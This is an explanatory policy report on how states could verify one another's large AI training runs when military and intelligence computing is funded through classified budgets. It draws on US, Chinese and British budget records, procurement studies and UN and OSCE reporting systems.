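# Verifying state compute use when military AI spending is classified

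## What verification means and why secret military computing is the hard case

Verification is any process by which one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Governments have used it for decades to check compliance with limits on missiles and nuclear material. Researchers now ask whether it could work for artificial intelligence, especially for the very large computations used to train the most capable models. Companies own much of the computing power for this, but armed forces and intelligence agencies also own or rent some. They can pay for it through classified budgets and keep it in buildings that outsiders cannot enter. An agreement that covered only companies would leave a government free to run the same computations at military sites.

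States care about verification because restraint is risky when only one side practices it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but fail to because neither can rely on the other. Better verification can change what is politically possible. They note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the options for arms control and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

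### What a training run needs

An AI model is a large set of stored numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Computers feed examples into the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or label an image, is called inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

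Ordinary processors are too slow for this. Developers use AI chips, which do huge numbers of such operations side by side, and they link thousands of them with fast connections because chips that share a run must keep exchanging results. "Compute" is the usual word both for this hardware and for the amount of calculation done on it. A short formula connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

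Peak speed is the most FLOP per second one chip can do under ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the run achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

A standard example is a run of 10^27 FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and the run achieves 40% utilization, each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, and the run needs 10^12 chip-seconds of work. A single chip would take about 31,700 years. To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the developer needs about 116,000 chips. If each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run draws about 230 megawatts throughout and uses about 556 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

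These inputs are round working assumptions, not the specification of any one product. Peak speed needs the most care, because the same chip does more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. A verifier has to know both the chip model and the number format before a maker's figure means anything. Utilization depends on the design of the run and the skill of the engineers. The answer moves a good deal when the inputs do:

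| Case | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Standard example | 116,000 | 231 MW |
| Utilization of 30% instead of 40% | 154,000 | 309 MW |
| Utilization of 50% instead of 40% | 93,000 | 185 MW |
| Chips twice as fast, at 3 kilowatts each | 58,000 | 174 MW |
| 300 days instead of 100 | 39,000 | 77 MW |

The 300-day case matters most for concealment because a state willing to wait can do the same run with a third of the chips and power, though it still uses 556 gigawatt-hours in total. The delay may be a serious disadvantage in a race.

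### Why chips are easier to check than data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who holds them can copy them onto a drive and move them without leaving much trace. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool.

A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Verification of Frontier AI*, breaks this advantage into five properties. Compute is necessary, as shown by the amount used to train the leading models, which has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because large clusters take up physical space and resources, and quantifiable because inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. It is "excludable", meaning a government can deny it to someone, as export controls already do.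 It is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

Concentration is the property most relevant to military computing. A defense ministry can hide what it spends and where it builds, but if it wants 116,000 leading chips, it has to get most of them from the same few factories as everyone else. This may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip while it tried to build its own chip industry, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese effort was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, verifiers will be able to infer less about the Chinese military's chips from a foreign supplier's sales records.

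Compute is also an imperfect proxy for the finished model's capabilities, which are what states worry about. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware. If researchers find a method that halves the compute a given model needs, 58,000 of the chips in the standard example can do in 100 days what took 116,000 before, and a limit fixed at 10^27 FLOP will not account for the change. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that such progress may be rapid. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that showing a limit was set at the right number of operations needs a separate analysis from proving that a run stayed below it.

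### Prover, verifier and declaration

Harack and colleagues use "prover" for the state trying to show that it complies and "verifier" for the state checking. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both. A verifier can work unilaterally, using satellite images and intelligence operations that don't need the prover's consent. Arms controllers call these methods national technical means. The two states can also cooperate, with the prover letting the verifier examine its sites, records or machines.

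Cooperative checking usually starts with a declaration, in which a state lists its sites, chips or training runs. Inspectors then assess whether the declaration is correct and complete. Suppose a government declares two military data centers with 10,000 AI chips in each. The declaration is correct if each center holds 10,000 chips, and complete if the government has no other military data centers.

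Baker and colleagues divide AI verification along nearly the same line. The first part is to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, which means confirming that models and their outputs were produced as the prover claims and have the properties the agreement requires. The second part is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. Here they distinguish between hiding the hardware, either in a secret data center or by scattering a large collection of chips over many places, and declaring a data center but leaving out one of its runs. By "large-scale" they mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. On the assumptions of the standard example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the scope includes uses well below 10^27 FLOP.

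Completeness is the harder of the two to establish for any kind of weapon or technology, because even a hundred clean inspections cannot prove that no hidden building exists. Finding one would prove the declaration incomplete, but short of that, the verifier can only limit where a state could hide a building and make cheating more expensive.

Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance is also thought to make a state less secure. They call this the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as where the compute is and how much of it there is, could give away other strategic information. For example, a government that declared 116,000 chips at a named air base would tell its rival how much military AI work it can do and where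 to attack.

A company faces a similar problem with its trade secrets, but its government can order it to admit inspectors. When a data center belongs to an army or an intelligence agency, the state that holds the secret is also the one that would have to grant access, and no higher authority can overrule it. Secrecy also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is strong for a civilian site, where the owner has little reason to turn inspectors away. But armies routinely turn outsiders away from secret sites, usually for reasons unrelated to AI, so a refusal there is weak evidence of a violation.

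Some proposals exclude military systems, but Harack and colleagues include them. They assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a future treaty may have to cover those uses, so any useful verification scheme must be compatible with secrecy.

### Site, chip count and computation

Checking a secret training run involves establishing whether a site exists, how many chips it holds, and what those chips computed. Secrecy makes each of these harder to establish in a different way, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the next.

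Secrecy is least effective at hiding that a computing facility exists. A state can leave a building out of its published budget and off maps, but the building still needs land, a roof, cooling and a very large electricity supply. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are suited to this level of detail, the "broad shape" of a rival's investment in computing and power. Secrecy is most effective at hiding a facility's purpose and owner. An analyst may see a large new data center and be unable to tell whether it serves a bank, a cloud company or a signals intelligence agency, and one building may serve all three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can also avoid location-based checks by renting data center capacity in another jurisdiction. States could use the same method.

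Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, a state could divide the standard run among ten sites of about 11,600 chips and 23 megawatts each. Picking out ten modest buildings among ordinary ones and showing that they are part of the same run is much harder than finding one 230-megawatt campus.

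Counting the chips is harder, since they can't be seen from outside the building. Power use allows only a rough estimate. If an analyst knows that a site draws 231 megawatts, but only that each chip accounts for between 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatts, the site may hold anywhere from about 92,000 to 154,000 chips. That estimate can distinguish a giant cluster from a small one, but it can't confirm a declared figure to within a few thousand chips, and a few thousand chips missing from one site could be in use at another. A closer count requires purchase records or people inside the building, and a classified program is designed to withhold both.

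What the chips computed is almost entirely secret. The same hardware can train a language model, run an existing one, or simulate an explosion. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computations, and that unilateral verification is therefore of limited use for this purpose. The direct evidence would be the models, the data and the code, which Baker and colleagues list as the sensitive information that any acceptable scheme must protect, especially from theft. A military's data might be intercepted communications, and its model might reveal which targets it is interested in.

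A verifier does not always need to answer the last question, however, because the formula can also be used to calculate the most computing a site could have done. Suppose inspectors confirm that a secret site holds 10,000 chips of the standard type and that no more can arrive unnoticed. In a year, those chips could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, or 7.9 × 10^26 at 100%, which no real run achieves. The inspectors can therefore conclude, without seeing any code, that the site did not complete a run of 10^27 FLOP by itself within the year. The argument holds only if the chips were not working with others elsewhere, which again raises the question of completeness. It also fails for large sites, because a chip count cannot show whether a building with 116,000 chips spent its hundred days on a forbidden training run or on legal inference.

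### The US-China talks of 2026

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University.

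China and the United States set out the form of their AI dialogue during Xi's state visit to the United States in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the same two steps under the name "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a hotline may help in a crisis,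 but the caller chooses what to disclose. Neither side's list of outcomes mentions a limit on training runs, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's text. Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump had rejected global AI regulation.

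Bessent gave the most specific version a day later. He told CNBC, in remarks that Reuters carried, that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no such pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Neither government has published terms for verifying it.

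The pledge would be hard to verify even if both governments wanted to try. Whether a person approved a strike depends on what happened inside a weapon system or a command post, and Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today and a "limited" one after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about rules on what data centers compute, which they consider unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years, even though they assume that some of the data centers belong to armies and intelligence agencies.

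## How computing disappears inside defense and intelligence budgets

A government looking for a rival's military data centers might begin with the rival's published budget, because buying chips requires approved spending. In the United States, an agency requests the money, Congress appropriates it, officials sign a contract, and a supplier delivers the equipment. The public can lose track of a purchase at every one of these steps, sometimes because the information is secret and sometimes only because accountants record the purchase under another name.

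### Two totals for intelligence

Two programs fund US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Program pays for work that serves policymakers or several departments at once. It covers all of the CIA and the strategic work of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The government publishes a single total for each program, called the topline, and keeps the contents of the budget secret.

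The administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* lists a request of $50.0 billion for the military program. The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Both offices said they would release nothing more about the classified contents. The law requires disclosure of only the national total. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Secretary of Defense publishes the military total by choice and has released totals going back to 2007.

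The year before, the administration had requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence and $33.6 billion for military intelligence. The national request therefore stayed flat, while the military request rose by $16.4 billion, or almost half. The increase could pay for a great deal of computing, but it could equally pay for satellites or for intelligence work in the war with Iran, and no public document shows which.

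The two programs overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that some programs receive money from both, and that the military program may pay to expand the capacity of systems belonging to the national one. A single NSA data center could receive money from both without being visible in either total. Much of this money is also part of the defense budget, so an analyst who adds the two totals to published defense spending will count some of it twice.

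Congress sees more than the public because intelligence officials send the House and Senate intelligence committees classified justification books that detail each program. A committee member with the right clearance may know what a data center cost but cannot pass the figure to a foreign government.

### Classified lines and special access programs

The Pentagon also has secret spending outside the intelligence programs. Its public budget books contain lines titled only "Classified Programs", which give an amount but no purpose. For years, the Air Force's budget has included tens of billions of dollars that pass through to other organizations, so the service named on a budget may not be the organization that spends the money.

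Some secret spending goes to special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than an ordinary secret or top secret classification. Even people with a top secret clearance need individual approval to learn about one. The government acknowledges some of these programs and keeps the existence of others secret. US law requires the Pentagon to report on them to Congress's defense committees every year. For the most sensitive programs, the Secretary of Defense can waive the full report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. If the Pentagon carried out a large training run within a waived program, very few elected officials would know about it.

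A secret program may also have a public title. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The program is publicly described as accelerating "disruptive capabilities", with details available at a higher classification. The accompanying spreadsheet places the money in a research line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", which doesn't mention AI. These public entries don't show how much of the money, if any, is for computing.

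Officials withhold different facts about different purchases. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), which set out what the Secretary's office wants to buy, include a 2026 purchase of 11 items for a radiological and nuclear defense program at $98,000 each, but give the contractor and its location as "Classified". For the Pentagon's largest AI purchase, an outsider can learn very little beyond the total.

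### The AI Arsenal and the $46 billion request

The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for that purchase, called the "AI Arsenal", in April 2026. The Department of War plans to build hardened data centers at several sites and install a first fleet of AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. Each building would be accredited as a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a site approved for handling highly classified intelligence. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported that a Pentagon official described the project to reporters as "government-owned AI infrastructure" that would support the whole federal government.

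Other press reports gave different numbers. Defence Blog, a military news site, described a $4.2 billion program called Sovereign AI Infrastructure. VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem*, an Indonesian article based on Russian state media, gave a total of $46 billion. A reader could easily assume that the reports describe three separate programs and add up the figures.

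The spreadsheet in the Department of War's overview lists the whole $46.0 billion request as Sovereign AI Infrastructure. The largest part is $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal. Another $4.2 billion is for equipment for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks, and the remaining $12.3 billion is for DISA's operations and maintenance.

| Request for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Type of money | Public description |
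|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Procurement, Secretary's office | SCIF data centers, GPUs and supercomputers |
| DISA equipment | $4.2 billion | Procurement | Infrastructure for AI systems |
| DISA operations | $12.3 billion | Operations and maintenance | Facility repairs and upgrades |
| **Sovereign AI Infrastructure, total** | **$46.0 billion** | | |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence (separate) | $2.4 billion | Research and development | Details classified |
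| AI Pace Setting Projects (separate) | $0.5 billion | Research and development | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

Sources use the names inconsistently, which accounts for some of the confusion. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a law firm's summary, uses "sovereign AI arsenal" for the full $46 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) covers only selected programs and leaves out operations money and classified funding, so it shows $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* puts DISA's operations request at $12.4 billion instead of $12.3 billion, probably because it includes a separate $85 million request for repairing DISA's buildings.

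The $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal is in a budget line called "Major Equipment", which received $474 million in fiscal 2025 and would grow to $30.7 billion under the new request. The columns for quantity and unit cost are blank, and the accompanying text names no sites. By contrast, the overview lists a request of $6.1 billion for 1,429 Army Patriot interceptors, or about $4.3 million each. The same calculation isn't possible for the AI Arsenal, so any estimate of how many chips it would buy depends on assumptions about prices and the share of the money that goes into buildings.

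The overview gives more detail about purpose. The Department of War wants regional computing centers inside and outside the continental United States, some next to military commands, and small containerized units for use in the field. The regional centers would support a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon intends to train models as well as run them, but the overview does not indicate how large the training runs would be. The plan also includes facilities that contractors would own and operate, so a verifier who looked only at government property would miss some of this "sovereign" computing.

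The department says it needs the money because it now has "fragmented, disconnected" GPU clusters, which different offices bought as they needed them. This is evidence that the armed forces already own AI chips and that their purchases are scattered across accounts that were never designed to produce a total for computing.

### One-time money that had not arrived

Congress normally funds defense through annual appropriations acts, which provide discretionary money. The administration instead asked Congress to provide the whole $46 billion as part of a $350 billion request for mandatory money. It wanted Congress to approve that request through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget legislation by a simple majority.

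According to the Congressional Research Service, Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, called the mandatory items "a one-time plus up" and said the department wanted more flexibility over when to commit the money. That flexibility makes the money harder to follow. A regular appropriations act comes with an explanatory statement that connects its provisions to individual budget lines. Congress provided about $152 billion for defense through reconciliation in 2025, funding broad purposes and specific weapons without such a statement. An AI Arsenal funded the same way could leave less of a public record than one in the regular budget.

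In June, Senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, two leading Republican appropriators, doubted that another reconciliation bill with defense money would pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option'*). Senate appropriators then tried to save some of the requests with a draft bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the proposed one-time spending into the regular budget, including $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Defense, 2027*). That was about a fifth of what the administration had wanted from reconciliation. The committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" Golden Dome's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

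On November 21, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, declared reconciliation "dead". He expected a final defense budget closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion, probably from the new Congress in 2027, according to a Breaking Defense report carried by VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page and to Beinart (2026) in *Coons*. Neither chamber had passed its defense appropriations bill, and a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 was funding the Pentagon. Such laws generally fund existing programs but not new ones.

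A foreign analyst who read the April request as $46 billion of new military computing would therefore have overestimated it by the full amount as of late November. An analyst could just as easily underestimate military computing if Congress never funds the AI Arsenal, because the Pentagon can still get chips by the same scattered routes it has used until now.

### Computing that budgets record as something else

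Many of those routes involve no purchase of chips. An agency can rent computing from a commercial cloud company, which buys the hardware and sells the government a service. Since 2022, the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), has let military offices order from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle up to a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) announced its plan for a successor in June 2026. Govly's *DISA Announces Acquisition Strategy for JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM) Core* (2026), a copy of the notice, describes an "indefinite quantity" contract open to several very large cloud providers. Offices place orders under such a contract as needs arise, so no one can tell from the original award how much computing they will eventually use, or whether they will use it to store payroll records or to train a model.

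It is also hard to tell how much of a private data center contract pays for AI chips. DISA gave Hewlett Packard Enterprise a $931 million agreement to modernize the agency's data centers, and HPE (2025) described it as a ten-year deal to provide cloud and AI services. That averages $93 million a year, but the price covers both services and equipment, so the share for AI chips could be large or close to zero.

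Software purchases can also hide computing. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that military commands buy most AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training exercises and repairs. Lackey's company sells such software and would gain from the dedicated budget line he argues for, but his description of the accounts does not depend on that argument. If a software subscription includes use of the supplier's chips, an office may pay for a large amount of inference without recording any of it as computing. The Pentagon has a special appropriation for software, but only as a limited pilot.

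Vendors sometimes supply computing at a discount or free. Amazon Web Services offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. If an agency uses $100 million of cloud computing in a year and pays for $40 million of it with credits, its accounts will show only $60 million of spending. An estimate of its computing based on that figure will be 40% too low.

A private company can pay for the hardware behind these services even when it sits inside classified facilities. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Leidos, a defense contractor, are among the companies bringing commercial AI clouds into such facilities. In November 2025, Amazon announced a much larger project, an investment of up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers. It planned to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its government cloud regions, including those for secret and top secret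 work. The standard run of 10^27 FLOP described earlier needs about 231 megawatts, so this capacity could in principle power five such runs at once, though it will serve many customers and kinds of work. The investment is on Amazon's books, and the government's budget will show only the fees that agencies later pay. Amazon gave its power figure in a public press release, but the Pentagon's description of the AI Arsenal doesn't include one.

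An investment fund could also let some AI spending bypass annual appropriations almost entirely. The Department of War requested $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in AI hardware and other technologies. The department expects investment returns and proceeds from government assets to finance the fund after that, which would leave Congress with no yearly request to examine.

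Poor records add to the uncertainty even where nobody is trying to hide anything. The Pentagon failed its first department-wide audit in 2018 and has failed every year since, most recently in December 2025. The auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts as a whole, though they did not conclude that money had been stolen. Congress has ordered the department to get a clean audit by the end of 2028. These failures matter for verification because a declaration of chips has to be correct and complete. If a military cannot reliably list its own property, it may leave out a cluster by mistake, and another state may reasonably suspect that it did so on purpose.

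### China's official budget and the estimates around it

China publishes much less about its military spending than the United States does. The government announces a defense total each March, usually with the percentage increase and a few sentences on priorities. Its 2019 defense white paper also divided 2017 spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment accounted for 428.8 billion yuan, or 41% of the total. That category covers research, testing, purchases and repairs for all weapons and systems, and the white paper doesn't break it down even as far as the single vague line that contains the AI Arsenal.

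Outside researchers agree that China's official defense budget understates its military spending, but they disagree about how much. For 2024, the government announced about 1.67 trillion yuan ($231 billion), while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated $314 billion. SIPRI counts spending that it believes falls outside the official budget, such as some military research, the paramilitary People's Armed Police and payments to retired soldiers. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power put the true figure 40% to 90% above the announced one, at roughly $330 billion to $450 billion.

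Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated China's 2022 military spending at $711 billion. Much of the gap between her figure and lower estimates comes from her adjustment for lower Chinese wages and prices, which estimates what the same labor and goods would cost in the United States. The adjustment is reasonable for soldiers' pay, although economists argue about its size. It works poorly for imported AI chips, because Chinese buyers pay at least the world price, and often more under US export controls.

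None of these estimates is precise enough to expose a computing program. The Pentagon's range alone is $120 billion wide, more than two and a half times the American request for Sovereign AI Infrastructure. China could spend as much as that request on computing every year without moving its total outside the range. The research spending that SIPRI adds is the part most likely to include AI work and among the hardest to estimate.

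### Military-civil fusion

China's civilian and military computing overlap by policy. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, the government encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and facilities. A university laboratory might develop a model for the People's Liberation Army on a computer that a provincial government paid for. The defense budget might then include the research contract but not the computer, or it might include neither.

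China's national supercomputing centers show how hard it is to separate military from civilian computing. They serve universities, weather forecasters and industry. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, including the national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, saying their work supported military modernization or weapons programs. The finding came from a rival government and did not establish how much of each center's computing time went to the military. Even with exact shares, an accountant would still have to decide what fraction of a civilian computer belongs in a defense budget.

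American agencies also rent machines from companies that serve civilian customers, so the policy is less distinctive than its name can make it sound. The important difference for an outsider is in the public records. Amazon publishes accounts for its shareholders and the Pentagon publishes many of its contracts, while a Chinese provincial computing center may publish neither accounts nor contracts in a form that foreigners can check.

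### What Chinese procurement notices reveal

PLA units publish some of their tenders and contract awards so that suppliers can bid. *Harnessed Lightning* (Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. From these it estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. The estimate predates the present scale of AI training and is based on purchases that the military was willing to publish. The contracts are better evidence of what kinds of AI the PLA wanted, such as autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis, than of its total computing power.

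Procurement notices sometimes identify the hardware. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), another CSET study, Fedasiuk and two colleagues found 97 individual AI chips in the PLA's public purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024 that, despite US export restrictions, an unnamed PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three Nvidia A100 chips in October 2023 and a more advanced H100 chip in January.

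Purchases this small help enforce export controls because they show that banned chips were reaching military buyers. They reveal little about large training runs, since the standard example of such a run needs about 116,000 chips and a unit that posts a tender for three chips is probably equipping a laboratory. An army building a large cluster would have good reason to keep the order out of public tenders, or to let a contractor or state-owned company place it.

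A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but the contracts went to 1,560 organizations, many of them private companies and universities without a long history of defense work. Military AI work could therefore be taking place in many locations, and a verifier could not tell from a supplier's name on a contract whose computers it used or how large they were.

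### Britain's single intelligence account

Democracies with fairly detailed budgets can have the same gaps. Britain publishes one combined total, the Single Intelligence Account, for MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, without showing what any of them spends on computing. The public learned of one of the agencies' largest cloud purchases in October 2021, when the Financial Times reported that they had agreed to store classified material with AWS and use its tools for AI and data analysis. Industry experts estimated the deal's value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years.

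Britain's Ministry of Defence was more open in September 2025, when it announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure system of its own. The Treasury and Parliament can compare that price with other contracts. A foreign government would still need another way to find out how many AI chips the system contains.

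## What published military budgets can and cannot prove

Since the 1970s, governments have tried to make military budgets reliable enough for states to judge one another by. Those efforts produced two official reporting systems, one at the United Nations and one in Europe, and independent researchers publish a third set of figures. These sources show how far outsiders can rely on a state's accounts without the right to inspect the underlying records, though none of the three was designed to track computing.

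### The UN form and the states that leave it blank

The UN Report on Military Expenditures is a voluntary annual filing. The General Assembly calls on every member state to report its spending for the latest fiscal year by April 30, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), repeated the call in a note to governments. The most detailed version of the form is a grid with columns for land, naval, air and other forces, and rows for personnel; operations and maintenance; procurement and construction; and research and development. Procurement has further rows for items such as aircraft, missiles, ships and ammunition. A government can instead fill in only the four main rows, report a single total, or submit a "nil report" if it has no military spending.

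The form has no row for computing. A military data center could go under "electronics facilities", its chips under "electronics and communications", and a cloud contract under "purchased services". Governments can also omit detail. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) reproduces a return in which Australia put its entire A$14.1 billion of procurement, roughly US$9 billion, in the row for "Other". Nothing suggests that Australia was hiding anything, but the 116,000 chips used in the standard training run would cost about $5.8 billion on the assumptions set out below, so spending on the cluster could fit within that one row.

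Sixty-two governments had replied when the UN compiled that report in July 2025. Of these, 23 used the full form, 23 used the simplified form, and seven sent a single figure. According to Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, participation peaked at 81 states for 2001 and ranged from 30 to 46 in the five years before a recovery in 2023.

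The United States, China, Russia and India, which together account for more than half of the world's military spending, were not among the 62. Wezeman and Wezeman found at the end of 2023 that the latest American return covered 2015, the latest Russian one 2020 and the latest Chinese one 2021. Saudi Arabia had never sent one.

The UN does not audit the military spending figures that states submit. UNODA's *Military Expenditures* explains that publishing them "encourages their verification and analysis", which leaves the checking to others. The General Assembly only encourages states that do not report to explain why, as UNODA (2025) reminded them, and it has set no penalty for a false report. Kuwait submitted a nil report in 2025, which the UN entered in the official record alongside those of Andorra and Liechtenstein, two countries without armies. SIPRI (2026) puts Kuwait's military spending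 that year at $8.1 billion, only 1.5% more than the year before. The nil report may have been a clerical mistake.

A state can answer the UN's request honestly without disclosing anything that isn't already public. To help governments report, SIPRI's *Compendium of examples to A Practical Guide to State Participation* (2022) fills in sample forms from budgets that the countries had already published.

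### The Vienna Document's private exchange

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has a stricter system. Its 57 participating states include the United States and Russia but not China. Under the Vienna Document, a 2011 agreement on military confidence-building, each must send the others its military budget every year, using the categories of the UN form. The figures stay private, which ought to make governments more willing to share them. Forty-six states reported for 2022, a much higher rate than the UN's, but Wezeman and Wezeman list Russia's failure to report to the OSCE among the most notable gaps in military transparency in 2023.

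Under the Vienna Document, participating states can question one another's budgets and should answer such questions fully and promptly, but the exchange is informational only. Inspectors can visit military units to check the troops and weapons a state has reported, but they have no similar right to examine its accounts. A government that sends a false budget therefore risks little more than awkward questions from other states.

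### What SIPRI adds

SIPRI's researchers collect budgets, white papers and finance statistics themselves rather than depending on governments to fill in a form, and they try to apply one definition of military spending to every country. But they still start from official data. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, they accept national figures as accurate until they find convincing information to the contrary, and they make no estimate for a country that publishes nothing. The United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the world's largest AI data centers, has been missing from SIPRI's data since 2014.

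SIPRI's estimate for China, about 1.4 times the official budget, depends heavily on assumptions about military research spending. Its researchers take the central government's science and technology budget and subtract the money that goes to civilian agencies that publish annual reports. They assume the rest goes to agencies with military or security roles, and count 90% of it as military. SIPRI describes estimates of this spending as "educated guesswork". A Chinese military AI laboratory would probably get much of its computing money from this part of the budget.

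Russia publishes more of its budget in principle, but classifies most of it. SIPRI estimates that the classified share of the national defense budget rose from 73% in 2024 to about 79% in 2025. SIPRI often revises its figures when better evidence turns up, but it cannot require governments to produce invoices, so a false figure that nobody contradicts will enter its database.

### Sixteen years of talks about cutting budgets

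Diplomats once hoped to use cuts in military budgets as a form of arms control. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly approved the idea by 83 votes to 2. China, France, Britain and the United States then refused to join the committee meant to distribute the money, and the committee never formally met.

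Michael Spies's history of the talks (UNODA, 2019) records the American objections that states had no standard way to measure military spending and no means of verifying a cut. These were serious problems, because a government with a budget of 100 could move research worth 10 to a civilian ministry and announce a 10% cut without ending any projects.

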